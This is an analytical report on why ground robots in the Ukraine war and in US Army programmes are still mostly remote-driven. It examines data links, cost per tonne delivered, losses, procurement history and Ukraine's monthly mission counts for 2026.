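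Each kind of link fails for different reasons, so crews combine them. One of the 92nd's supply robots has 16 connection points and automatically switches to the best link. Three independent links that each work 80% of the time would leave the robot with no connection only 0.8% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because woods or a strong jammer can affect several links at once. The extra equipment also costs money and uses power. Even this company can't cover some forested areas, so soldiers carry supplies through them on foot.

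### A reason to want autonomy

Poor links should make armies want self-driving robots more, just as they encouraged autonomy in underwater vehicles and FPV drones. Aircraft have much better reception than ground robots but became autonomous sooner, so the link was probably not the deciding factor.

Customers want ground robots that can keep working after losing their data link. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that Tencore, the maker of the AI Kit, is still working on letting robots continue without an operator, communications or satellite positioning. The company says it can't complete most of the missions customers ask for without this ability. InternetUA had already reported that the kit could continue along a route after losing its operator, so the remaining problem is probably doing this without satellite positioning as well. Tencore has a reason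 to exaggerate demand for its product, but much less reason to admit that the product can't yet meet it.

Khartiia's laser-scanned route is more encouraging. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that the robot drove 93% of the 20 kilometres by itself and the operator took over for 1.4 kilometres. Militarnyi says the software makes robots less dependent on a continuous link, including Starlink. This helps because a supervisor can manage with occasional messages, while a driver needs live video. But the robot needed a good link for those 1.4 kilometres, and operators can't choose where they will have to take over.

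Bad communications hold back autonomy in some ways. Jamming that blocks satellite positioning prevents the simplest kind, in which a vehicle follows a list of waypoints. RAND notes that putting the self-driving computer on the robot makes the robot more expensive, while putting it somewhere else makes the robot depend on the link again. Developers also have less freedom to test unfinished software if they can't reach a robot that goes wrong.

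Good data links may have slowed autonomy more than bad ones, because operators who could keep control remotely did not have to wait for better software. Starlink let Ukraine steer naval drones manually across the Black Sea, and fibre-optic cable let FPV pilots stay in control under jamming. Ground forces have also kept using remote driving. *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* (Amir, September 2026) describes the conversion of crewed vehicles the army already owned.

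Poor communications help explain why armies have been slow to field ground robots more than why those robots have been slow to become autonomous. A robot that its crew can control only from a few hundred metres away, like the Uran-9 in Syria, is hardly worth buying in large numbers. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that Starlink appears to have improved communications with Ukrainian robots, though crews still need backup radios and airborne relays. Ukraine passed 25,000 robot missions a month with this mix of links, so poor communications no longer prevent large-scale use, but they still limit where robots can go. The Lowy Institute also cites a Ukrainian officer who described conditions in which robots fail to arrive four times out of five. The officer blamed Russian drones and rough terrain, but a robot that keeps stopping to reconnect gives the drones more time to find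 it.

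## Cost, losses and supply

Cost may be a simpler explanation for why aircraft are ahead than terrain or radio communication. Small drones are cheap, so armies could buy and lose thousands of them while developers improved the designs. Ground robots cost more, and until recently there were far fewer of them. Ukraine's industry produced $6.3 billion worth of aerial drones in 2025 but only $252 million worth of ground robots, according to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026).

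### What the vehicles cost

Ground robots cost far more than basic FPV drones, which sell for a few hundred dollars. The Hoover Institution gives $24,000 for a typical robot. Tencore's TerMIT, a tracked carrier with a payload of up to 300 kilograms and a range of 20 kilometres, cost about $13,000 in 2025 (NV, 2025), and some versions cost as much as $50,000 (dev.ua, 2025). DevDroid, another Ukrainian maker, charges about $30,000 for a robot and $50,000 for one with a Browning machine gun, according to CEPA. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives a price of only $10,000 to $30,000 for one of DevDroid's armed robots, though that may not include the gun.

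Western vehicles cost more than Ukrainian ones. Early models of the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport, an American carrier that follows infantry on foot, cost around $100,000 each, while the Ukrainian Vepr costs $8,000 to $20,000, according to the U.S. Army article *Let's Make Innovative Ideas*. The American vehicle's price is therefore 5 to 12 times as high, but it carries 2,000 pounds and the Vepr only 600, so it costs about 1.5 to 4 times as much per pound of payload.

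A high price doesn't always stop a military from using an unmanned vehicle. Ukraine's naval drones cost $221,000 to $250,000 each, and Ukraine was using them against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in October 2022, when ground robots were still a project for enthusiasts. A warship can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so KSE Institute considers the boats good value even if Ukraine loses ten for each success. An FPV drone can also repay its price in one flight by destroying a vehicle, but a ground robot that carries water has to survive enough trips to be worth buying.

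### The cost of delivering a tonne

If a robot costs $P$, carries $m$ tonnes per trip and makes $n$ trips before the enemy destroys it, the hardware cost per tonne is

$$C = \frac{P}{nm}$$

Near Pokrovsk, one of the most dangerous parts of the front, a supply robot lasted an average of two sorties, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives typical loads of 200 to 300 kilograms. A $13,000 TerMIT robot that carries 200 kilograms twice delivers 0.4 tonnes, at $32,500 per tonne. This figure assumes that both loads arrive and nobody salvages the wreck, and it excludes batteries, repairs, the crew's pay and the small drone that usually watches over the robot.

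A lifespan of two trips can't be typical of the whole front, though. If each robot lasted two missions, Ukraine would have lost almost 16,000 robots in the 31,398 missions of October 2026, but even its production target for the year is only 50,000, or about 4,200 a month. Unless the fleet is shrinking, the average robot must last at least seven or eight missions. AllMind AI's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia* cites DevDroid's estimate that 10–15% of robots are lost in battle. If that is the loss rate per mission, it implies a similar lifespan of 7 to 10 missions.

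If a robot lasts eight trips, the cost falls to about $8,100 per tonne. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in a month at the start of 2026. At that cost per tonne, the brigade would use up about $2.4 million worth of robots a month, or nearly twice as much if each robot cost $24,000.

The best Western comparison is the Lancer, an all-terrain vehicle that the American company Forterra built to drive itself. Live in the Future's *Forterra Sent 105 'Autonomous' Vehicles Into Ukrainian Combat* calculates from company data that the hardware cost $17 per pound delivered, or about $37,500 per tonne. That is more than the TerMIT cost near Pokrovsk, although the figure should fall if the surviving Lancers keep making trips. After 1,100 missions, soldiers were still driving the Lancers by remote control,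 so the army was making little use of their autonomy.

### Parts from hobby drones and self-driving cars

Before the full-scale invasion, hobbyists were buying small motors, cameras, batteries and radios in large numbers, and smartphones had made motion sensors very cheap. Ukrainians improvised their first FPV drones in 2022 from commercial racing quadcopters. KSE Institute says ground robots developed more slowly in 2022 and 2023 partly because developers of aerial drones could start with ready-made components, software and training courses. Demand for aerial drones was also higher, and buyers had a better idea of what they would get.

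The head start that aircraft had included autonomy. A simple flight controller costs tens of dollars, and free software such as ArduPilot can fly an aircraft through a list of waypoints, so an autopilot was cheap enough to include without debating its cost.

ArduPilot can steer boats and ground vehicles as well as aircraft, so a robot maker can add waypoint navigation for about the same price as a drone maker. But hobbyists had no reason to produce a cheap module that distinguishes tall grass from a rock, because their aircraft flew above both. Cheap parts therefore explain why Ukraine had so many aerial drones so early better than they explain the difference in autonomy between aircraft and ground vehicles.

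The self-driving car industry worked on perception mostly for paved roads that it had mapped in advance. A robotaxi can carry several lidars and a powerful computer because it earns fares for years, but that equipment would make little sense on a robot that may last eight trips. The US Army describes its kits for heavy trucks, which let one crewed truck lead up to seven others, as expensive too, though a kit adds proportionally much less to the price of a large truck. Car makers have brought down the price of lidar, and some mass-produced lidars now cost a few hundred dollars.

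### When self-driving repays its price

A camera and a small computer board might add a few hundred dollars to a robot. Long-range lidars can cost many thousands, and the maker also has to develop the software and protect the equipment from mud and vibration. If the whole package costs $A$, it pays for itself through fewer losses when it prevents at least this share of them:

$$f = \frac{A}{P + A}$$

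To pay for itself on a $13,000 robot, a $3,000 package has to prevent 19% of losses, and a $30,000 package has to prevent 70%. Software might well prevent 19%, since some robots get stuck or stop on an exposed road when the link fails. It seems unlikely to prevent 70%, because so many robots are lost to mines or FPV drones. More expensive equipment doesn't yet make driving reliable either. The full-size research vehicles in the 2026 trials carried much better equipment than a TerMIT but still needed a human about once a kilometre.

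The package could also save the operator's time. Suppose an operator costs $20 an hour, including support, and a trip takes four hours. Saving all of that time is worth $80 a trip, so the $3,000 package needs 38 trips to pay for itself, about five times the lifespan estimated above. If the operator costs $100 an hour, as one might in a richer army, the package needs only eight trips.

An operator is worth more to Ukraine than their pay suggests, because the country is short of soldiers. But software frees operators only if one person can look after several robots, and Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. The robots also need repair crews, communications specialists and people to plan and scout routes. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* (2026) concludes that ground robots change the work an army's people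 do but don't reduce the number of people it needs.

Remote control already provides the largest benefit because, as RAND points out, the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. Armies therefore have a strong reason to buy ground robots but a weaker one to pay extra for robots that drive themselves.

### Mines, FPV drones and acceptable losses

Mines usually immobilise a robot, which gives FPV drones time to destroy it. Drone pilots can find robots by sight or by heat, and robots show up brightly on thermal cameras in cold weather. Robots are also slow. At 10 kilometres an hour, a 15-kilometre trip through the kill zone takes an hour and a half each way without stops. CEPA reports that wrecked robots litter the roads to Kostiantynivka.

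Tencore's chief executive, Maksym Vasylchenko, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. Two counts based on photographs, cited by The Insider, had found 207 destroyed Ukrainian robots and 71 Russian ones by April 2026. These counts look far too low, because at the rate Vasylchenko described, a single brigade would lose 207 robots in six to fifteen weeks. Official figures for Russian losses are inconsistent too. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026). Some of the robots hit may have survived.

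More armour would help against some of these threats, but it adds weight, heat and cost. Bidochko says Ukraine has mostly accepted higher losses in exchange for robots that are mobile and easy to replace.

The best-known example is a rescue in November 2025. A seriously wounded soldier had been stranded for 33 days in a settlement under Russian control. Ukrainian forces sent six robots, one after another, and lost all of them to mines, FPV drones and close-range gunfire. The 1st Separate Medical Battalion then sent a MAUL, a robot of its own design with an armoured capsule for the casualty. It hit an anti-personnel mine and drove 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel. A drone attacked it, but the capsule protected the soldier. The robot covered 64 kilometres in all and brought him back alive.

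The six lost robots cost about $144,000, at $24,000 each. Ukraine pays 15 million hryvnias, around $340,000, in compensation when a soldier dies, so the rescue made sense even in purely financial terms. Commanders accepted the losses mainly because a rescue on foot would have put more people in danger. One casualty can require a medic and two stretcher-bearers, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, and commanders would hardly have sent a seventh team on foot after losing six.

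The same reasoning applies to ordinary supplies. UNITED24 Media reports that soldiers on foot carry 40 to 50 kilograms each, so moving a tonne takes 20 to 25 trips. Even at the Pokrovsk price of $32,500 per tonne, a robot costs at most about $1,600 for each soldier trip it replaces. If a soldier's chance of dying on the trip is above roughly 0.5%, the robot costs less than the expected compensation alone. On a route where robots last two trips, the risk to a soldier is probably much higher than that.

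Russia could make a similar calculation, since its payment for a dead soldier would buy 15 to 17 Kuryer robots. Yet Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, says that commanders are afraid of losing expensive robots and find it easier to risk a soldier. Low prices let an army treat robots as attritable, meaning cheap enough to risk losing often, but only if its officers are willing to risk them.

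### Cargo drones as a substitute

Heavy aerial drones now deliver almost all the food, ammunition and water to some of the most forward Ukrainian positions, according to Bidochko. These multicopter bombers can carry supplies instead of munitions, usually over 15 to 20 kilometres. Each flight carries up to 15 kilograms, and a drone can move up to 100 kilograms in a night. KSE Institute notes that the drones supply positions ground vehicles can no longer reach.

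A cargo drone that carries 15 kilograms a flight needs 67 flights to move a tonne. If the drone costs $15,000, it has to last about 31 flights to match the cost per tonne of the robot that survives two trips, and 123 flights to match the one that survives eight. Cargo drones therefore compete best on the worst routes, where robots don't last long. Software that could handle difficult ground would otherwise be most valuable on those same routes, so cargo drones weaken the reason to develop it.

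The drones can't always replace ground robots. The drones' 15-kilogram payload is too small for a wounded soldier or a large generator, and ground robots can work under trees or when flying is too risky. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, ground robots handle up to 90% of deliveries.

Aerial drones can also carry the ground robot itself over difficult ground. Euromaidan Press' *Some Ukrainian bomber drones aren’t carrying bombs anymore. They’re carrying robots* (2026) describes a Russian video of a heavy drone carrying an explosive robot into action. In an earlier attack, a Ukrainian unit had to drive such a robot 19 kilometres over rough terrain. The airlift avoids most of the difficult driving, but the robot is still useful after the flight because it can drive through a bunker door.

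### Orders and deliveries in 2026

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy set a goal of producing at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026. *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal* (Altman, 2026) reports that in May the head of Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, was confident that Ukraine would reach it. The defence ministry separately planned to buy 25,000 in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025. By April it had signed 19 contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias, according to *Ministry of Defense of Ukraine Will Procure 25,000 UGVs* (Militarnyi, 2026). That sum would buy about 21,600 robots at the TerMIT's 2025 price.

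Value-added tax slowed orders for supply robots. An exemption for electric vehicles expired on 1 January, and Vasylchenko said the robots then became liable for the tax because Ukrainian law had no category for them. Officials could buy fewer robots with the budget and had to review prices before signing contracts.

The ministry narrowly missed its target. It ordered just over 22,000 robots in the first seven months, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. These are contracted robots, which arrive later. The clearest delivery figure comes from Tencore, which told Janes in July that it had delivered more than 4,000 robots over an undisclosed period (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). Tencore builds more than 300 a month, or about 3,600 a year, according to Defence Blog's *2,000 combat robots ordered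 for Ukraine in Germany deal*, so the national goal depends heavily on other makers.

According to Altman's interview, 280 companies make 550 models of ground robot. If the 50,000 robots were divided equally, there would be only about 90 of each model. A few companies make most of the sales, but the variety still makes it harder to get the cheap, standard parts that helped aerial drones.

Demand could grow much further. NUMO Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer that would benefit from higher demand, estimates that replacing most soldiers in frontline positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year. At such volumes, even a modest autonomy package uses money that could buy more vehicles. Fitting the $3,000 package to 25,000 robots would cost $75 million, enough to buy about 5,800 more TerMITs.

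## Military requirements, doctrine and procurement

Armies might have better self-driving ground robots by now if they had kept buying and improving the ones they had. The strongest example is the US Army, which has been trying to field large ground robots since 2000 but has cancelled most of them before soldiers could use them.

The Pentagon's spending is weak evidence that it neglected ground autonomy. In the 2021 fiscal year it spent $2.8 billion on uncrewed aircraft and $241 million on uncrewed ground vehicles, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1, according to a National Defense University study cited by Pat Acox in *The Autonomy Triad*. Acox, a vice-president at Forterra, which makes the Lancer, calls the gap in ground autonomy "self-inflicted". But the imbalance was larger in Ukraine, which had every reason to buy whatever worked. Its industry produced 25 times as much in aerial drones as in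 ground robots in 2025, by value.

Acox also cites a 2025 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. The report found that references to autonomy and robotics in strategic guidance documents had fallen by 40%, the second-largest drop of any technology area, and that most of the remaining discussion was about air and sea. Acox doesn't say which documents or years the count covers. Forterra would gain from more attention to the subject. Officials may mention a technology less often once they consider it routine.

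Two modest American projects suggest that difficult navigation was not the only cause of delay. The Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport, which carries loads for infantry, had to move 1,000 pounds 60 miles in under 72 hours, a requirement it could meet while averaging less than one mile per hour. Luber and Navas recount that the Army held a demonstration in 2017, chose a General Dynamics vehicle in 2018 and received 16 of them in 2022. The Army's leader-follower truck kits showed that uncrewed convoys were feasible, but eight years after the first installations, two companies were still building prototypes for a successor programme. Difficult navigation can't explain much of that delay, because the trucks only had to follow a human driver.

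### Future Combat Systems

The Army's first big attempt was Future Combat Systems (FCS), which began in 2000, the year Congress set a target for uncrewed ground combat vehicles by 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009) describes FCS as a plan for 14 crewed and uncrewed systems on one network. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (Pernin, Axelband and colleagues, 2012) calls it the largest acquisition the Army had ever planned.

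The larger ground robots were an armed vehicle, with heavy and light versions, and a load carrier called MULE, with versions for transport and mine clearing. All four versions and the crewed vehicles were supposed to use the same Autonomous Navigation System, so its future depended on vehicles that the Army might cancel for other reasons.

The Army deferred the heavy armed robot in its Future Combat Systems (FCS) programme in 2007, according to a timeline from GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a major restructuring of the whole programme, according to *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) and Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team* (Feickert, 2011). Defense Industry Daily's *BCTM/E-IBCT* attributes the Pentagon's cancellation of FCS that June to concerns about cost overruns, vehicle design and the structure of the contract, none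 of which was specifically about how well the robots drove.

Both versions of the MULE were cancelled next. The Army told Congress in a January letter that they "did not meet rapidly changing threats" or the Army's future needs, Malenic reported for Defense Daily. The Army then planned to put the navigation system on a new robot for jobs such as countering roadside bombs. GAO says the Army put considerable effort into developing and validating a requirement for this robot, but cancelled both the robot and the navigation system in 2011.

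The funding was small for such an ambitious project. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists $104.6 million in actual funding for the FCS ground robots in fiscal 2009 and another $499 million planned through 2013. The document's total of $853.5 million counts 2011 twice. Because the cancellations came in 2011, the Army probably never spent much of the planned money on these robots.

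This history fits the institutional explanation well, since the navigation system lasted eight years, until there were no vehicles left to put it in, though it doesn't show that the system would have worked. The cancellations extended beyond ground robots to the Army's new crewed vehicles and, in the January letter, to its work on Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. But the Navy kept flying its own version of Fire Scout. Aircraft had several military buyers, so one service's bad programme did less damage to the technology.

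In *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a National Research Council committee called perception "clearly the top priority" for vehicles that had to get from one place to another. It also complained that separate organisations were working on parts of the same engineering problem in separate programmes, and warned that getting robots to soldiers would take "more than technology development".

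### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army's next big attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a scout and escort for crewed fighting vehicles. Operators would control the robots from inside the crewed vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes the 2019 plan for three sizes. The light version would be expendable and weigh up to 10 tons, the medium version would weigh 10 to 20 tons, and the heavy version 20 to 30. The heavy version had to be as survivable as a crewed vehicle and carry weapons that could defeat every known enemy armoured vehicle.

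In January 2020 the U.S. Army chose QinetiQ to build four light Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes and Textron to build four medium ones. In 2023 it decided to start with the light version, and by March 2024 it had switched to a single vehicle that included elements of the medium design. Four companies were to build two prototypes each, for a total of about $24.7 million, according to the Army's *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*. That is about $3.1 million per vehicle, including design work.

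Textron's Ripsaw 3 won the competition in March 2025, but the Army stopped the programme in May. An Army official said it didn't want to depend on one company and pay "almost $3 million per copy". The same money would buy about 230 TerMITs, though a TerMIT couldn't keep up with a tank.

The software wasn't ready either. The Army had developed its own package, the Robotic Technology Kernel, and some companies thought the Army was too attached to it. Even the most optimistic Army leaders admitted that the package needed more work and that soldiers could use the first robots only for limited missions. After a test of off-road driving software in June 2024, one official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, confirmed in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025) that the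 Army had dropped the Robotic Technology Kernel.

The Army said it stopped because of the price, but that problem is hard to separate from the robot's limited autonomy. A $3 million robot is much worse value if it needs its own operators than if it can scout by itself.

### How requirements outgrow a prototype

Most additions to a list of requirements are sensible. A robot that escorts tanks has to keep up with them, so it needs a powerful engine and long-range sensors. These make it expensive, so planners want armour to protect it. Armour adds weight, which shortens the distance the robot can travel and may make it too heavy for the aircraft that was supposed to carry it. Meanwhile the enemy changes tactics, and planners add requirements in response. By the time a prototype works, the Army is judging it against a longer list than its designers received.

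Each added requirement also lowers the chance that any vehicle will qualify. If a prototype had an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement, it would have a 59% chance of meeting all of them if there were five, but only 12% if there were twenty. Requirements often conflict, as armour and range do, which lowers the chance further.

Under the Robotic Combat Vehicle's schedule, the winning company was supposed to deliver eight prototypes and then a second set, for which the Army planned to "add some new requirements".

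Three months after stopping the programme, the Army asked companies for a cheaper vehicle, costing less than $650,000. According to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025), the Army wants it to carry at least 2,200 pounds, travel 140 miles, and reach 34 miles per hour on roads and 25 off-road. It should have visual, thermal and audio sensors covering every direction. The Army also wants soldiers to be able to drive it by remote control, and the vehicle to have software for waypoint navigation, following a leader and standing guard.

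The TerMIT would not meet most of these requirements. It carries less than a third of the required load, travels less than a tenth of the required distance and is much slower. The comparison is slightly unfair because the American vehicle has to accompany armoured brigades. But an army that bases its requirements on the needs of armoured brigades will reject the kind of robot that has made most of the trips in Ukraine.

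### What the Army is buying instead

Miller proposes instead starting with a mission, such as clearing a path through obstacles, and looking for companies that can do it. The U.S. Army changed its agreements with three software companies so that they could use any vehicle they liked. It scheduled a demonstration for May 2026, partly to assess how reliable commercial driving software is, according to its *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*. The Army has also chosen four companies to develop robots that breach minefields.

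The U.S. Army's closest equivalent to Ukraine's supply robots is the Infantry Last Tactical Mile project, for resupply and evacuating casualties near the front. In August 2026 the Army selected six companies (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). Each will deliver four prototypes, an Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*, 2026). That makes 24 vehicles, while Ukraine ordered over 22,000 robots in the first seven months of 2026. An Army unit will try the prototypes in early 2027, before the decision on production.

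In June 2026 the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, worth nearly $20 million, to support its air defence units, according to Williams (2026), in *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*. The Pentagon as a whole is less far along. It planned a joint demonstration of ground robots in North Dakota for October, partly to find products for its new online drone marketplace. When Harper (2026) tried to open the marketplace's ground-vehicle section in late August, it was still "under development" (*U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*).

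### When the vendors step back

Chaney, the Army acquisition officer who argued that the ground is a physically harder environment than the air, also reported on the Army's ground-robot competition in Europe, which ended in Vilseck, Germany, in March. Three software companies brought Polaris off-road vehicles and tested them for supply, reconnaissance and casualty evacuation, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests Polaris autonomous ground vehicles in Germany*.

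Chaney found that each vendor's robot came with its own controller. A platoon with robots from three companies would need three sets of equipment and three training courses, and a soldier who could operate one robot might not be able to operate another. A QinetiQ director had already complained in C4ISRNET's *The Army is pushing for more interoperability between its robots* (2017) that every robot in the industry had its own controller.

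The Army has made some progress since the competition. In Operation Jailbreak, from May to August 2026, it had companies break into one another's systems so that the systems could communicate. It then announced that vehicles, sensors and weapons from different vendors could exchange data in real time (Ceder, 2026, *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*). But soldiers also need a common set of controls.

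Soldiers in Europe also struggled with the robots once the vendors' staff stepped back. Chaney treats this mainly as a problem of training and integration, but the robots' dependence on vendor staff could equally mean that the software was immature. A longer trial could help distinguish the two explanations. If soldiers' results improved steadily with practice, the problem was probably training.

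Chaney also found that no unit is set up to own the robots. An armoured company has posts for tank crews and access to mechanics who know tanks. If nobody's job is to operate and repair a robot, the commander has to borrow a soldier from other work, and the unit loses that skill when the soldier moves on.

Finally, Chaney says that Army budgets are designed for buying hardware. After buying a truck, an army pays for fuel and parts, but driving software also needs frequent updates, new data for new terrain, and engineers to fix the failures that soldiers report. If the budget pays mainly for vehicles, the software doesn't improve after delivery. The Army had partly recognised this by giving the Robotic Combat Vehicle a separate programme for its software.

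### Fitting a robot into a squad

A navy can give an uncrewed ship a whole task, such as patrolling an area or carrying sensors ahead of a fleet, and the nearest friendly vessel may be miles away. An uncrewed jet needs more coordination but still has its own airspace. Neither has to move with soldiers on foot, as ground vehicles often do.

A ground robot usually shares paths with soldiers who lie in long grass, sleep beside vehicles and change the plan with a hand signal. Civilians may be on the same road. A ten-ton robot driving at night can run people over, a danger that a supply drone at 300 metres doesn't pose, so commanders need to know exactly how the robot will behave before they let it drive itself among their own troops.

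A robot that carries supplies for an infantry unit also takes soldiers away from other work. An American infantry squad has nine soldiers, so if one watches a screen to drive the robot and another has to protect the driver, the squad has lost more than a fifth of its strength. Someone also has to charge the robot and pull it out of the mud. The army has to decide in its doctrine, its agreed way of fighting, whether the extra supplies are worth the soldiers' time.

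Small units in Ukraine adopted FPV drones quickly, so fitting into a small unit can't be an insurmountable obstacle for ground robots. But FPV pilots can work from a cellar, and their drones don't need a route through friendly positions on the ground. A ground robot that stays with a squad always has people nearby who can drive it or let it follow them. Sophisticated software is therefore less urgent, because the squad gets much of the benefit without it.

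### Integration or navigation

Chaney concludes that integration is now the main barrier. The Army official who dismissed industry's off-road software in June 2024 took the opposite view. Harper writes that the Pentagon has had more trouble fielding ground robots than aircraft or boats partly because of rough terrain and obstacles.

Some of this disagreement may come from when the statements were made. By December 2025 Miller was describing some vendors as "really, really good at off-road autonomy", and DARPA's RACER vehicles had just finished their trials with soldiers. But research vehicles in the 2026 trials still needed help every 400 to 1,400 metres at best, so navigation had not been solved when Chaney wrote.

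The two barriers also affect each other. Robert Rasch, an Army general, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the goal was to have one operator for four robots, rather than four operators for each robot. Suppose each robot drives at 10 kilometres an hour and needs two minutes of help after every kilometre. It drives for six minutes and then needs the operator for two, so it takes up a quarter of the operator's time. Four robots would take up all of it even if they never needed help at the same moment, and in practice some would have to wait. If they needed help only every 5 kilometres, the four would take up a quarter of the operator's time.

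A common controller would let one person switch between the robots, but the robots would get stuck just as often. Integration could therefore be the main barrier to using remotely driven robots, while navigation remained the main barrier to doing without the drivers. Chaney's findings are strong evidence about integration but weaker evidence about navigation, because soldiers can struggle with controllers and training whether or not the driving software is good.

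### Ukraine's robot units

Ukraine has removed many of the obstacles Chaney lists. It made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024, and brigades such as the 92nd have companies that specialise in ground robots. These units have their own drivers, navigators and repairmen, so the robots go to people whose job is to use them.

Units can also buy equipment more directly. The defence ministry still signs large central contracts, but units can order through Brave1 Market, an online catalogue run by the government's defence technology cluster, partly using points they earn for confirmed hits on Russian targets. A brigade can try a robot, complain to the manufacturer and choose a different model next time. A company doesn't have to meet a single national list of requirements before anyone uses its product.

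Ukraine must have at least as much trouble as the US Army with incompatible controllers and spare parts, because its ground robots come from so many makers and in so many models. Its units still use them on a huge scale, which suggests that a determined army can tolerate separate controllers. Dedicated crews probably help, because they can learn one or two models well.

Ukraine's defence minister counted more than 9,000 ground-robot missions in March 2026, according to SOFX's *Army’s new robotics hub seeks dual-role UGV for resupply and casualty evacuation*, and the total passed 25,000 in August. Better organisation and larger orders are much more likely causes of this growth than better driving software. The software can't have improved enough in five months to explain it, since people were still steering most of the robots.

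Better organisation hasn't removed the need for human drivers, however, which is evidence against institutions being the main reason robots still need them. The Lancers are the hardest case for the institutional explanation, because soldiers kept driving them by remote control even though they came with self-driving software.

Ukraine is an imperfect test because its demand for cheap, short-lived robots gives manufacturers little reason to spend years developing software. The Lancer crews may also have had too little training to trust the autonomy, or good reasons to drive manually under fire. The American record doesn't explain why Russia, which has a different procurement system, has also relied on remote drivers.

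The American assessment in early 2027 could provide better evidence, because ordinary soldiers will be using vehicles built around commercial driving software. It will help answer the question only if the Army publishes how often soldiers had to take over from the software, and why.

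## What ground robots do in Ukraine and who drives them

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of explanations for why ground robots still have drivers. Ukrainian forces used far more of these robots in 2026 than before, and the defence ministry publishes a monthly count. The increase suggests that an army can use ground robots widely before they can drive themselves.

### The monthly count

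Ukrainian units carried out 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). That is seven monthly steps, so the average growth was

$$\left(\frac{25{,}143}{7{,}511}\right)^{1/7} - 1 \approx 0.19$$

or about 19% a month. At that rate, the number of missions doubles every four months.

The ministry later revised the summer figures slightly. The table uses the revised series from Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) and a November figure from UNITED24 Media.

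| Month (2026) | Missions | Change on previous month | Missions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | +6% | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | +14% | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | +22% | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | +27% | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | +19% | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | +20% | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | +26% | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | +13% | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | +10% | 1,013 |
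| November | 31,769 | +1% | 1,059 |

Growth slowed in the autumn. If it had stayed at 19% a month after August, there would have been about 42,000 missions in November. Missions per day still rose by almost 5% from October to November, but the monthly total rose by less because November is a day shorter. Mud, losses, or a shortage of robots or trained crews could have caused the slowdown, and the totals don't show which.

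Some of the earlier growth may come from better record-keeping. Units log each mission in DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software, and specialists from the Brave1 technology cluster verify it. The unit then earns points that it can exchange for equipment, so a crew that used to deliver water without reporting it now has a reason to log the trip. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) notes that DELTA's reporting for ground robots had expanded. It also gives a total of just over 2,900 missions for November 2025, which means the count rose about 2.6-fold in the two months to January, much faster than at any point in 2026. This jump is the most likely to include trips that crews were already making but not recording.

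Record-keeping can't explain all of the growth, though. Bidochko reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. That is growth of about 21% a month, close to the national rate, measured by cargo weight rather than logged missions. This is only one brigade, and an unusually keen one, since it earned more points for robot missions than any other unit in March.

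Much of the increase up to March came from units that were new to ground robots. The ministry counted 67 units using them in November 2025 and 167 in March, while average monthly missions per unit rose only from about 43 to 54. Growth of this kind can happen without any improvement in how the robots drive.

### Supplies, casualties and a little combat

All of the missions in the table are for logistics or evacuation. Some press reports, including UNITED24 Media's on the August total, say the figures also cover combat tasks. The ministry may have started the confusion. In the spring it called the March missions "combat and logistical", but its September release lists the March figure under logistics and evacuation.

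Combat makes up 2% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot tasks, and logistics and evacuation make up about 95%. If the whole army had the same proportions, there would have been roughly 670 combat missions in November in addition to the 31,769 logistics and evacuation missions. This is a guess, because the brigade has a battalion dedicated to ground robots and may well attack with them more often than other units.

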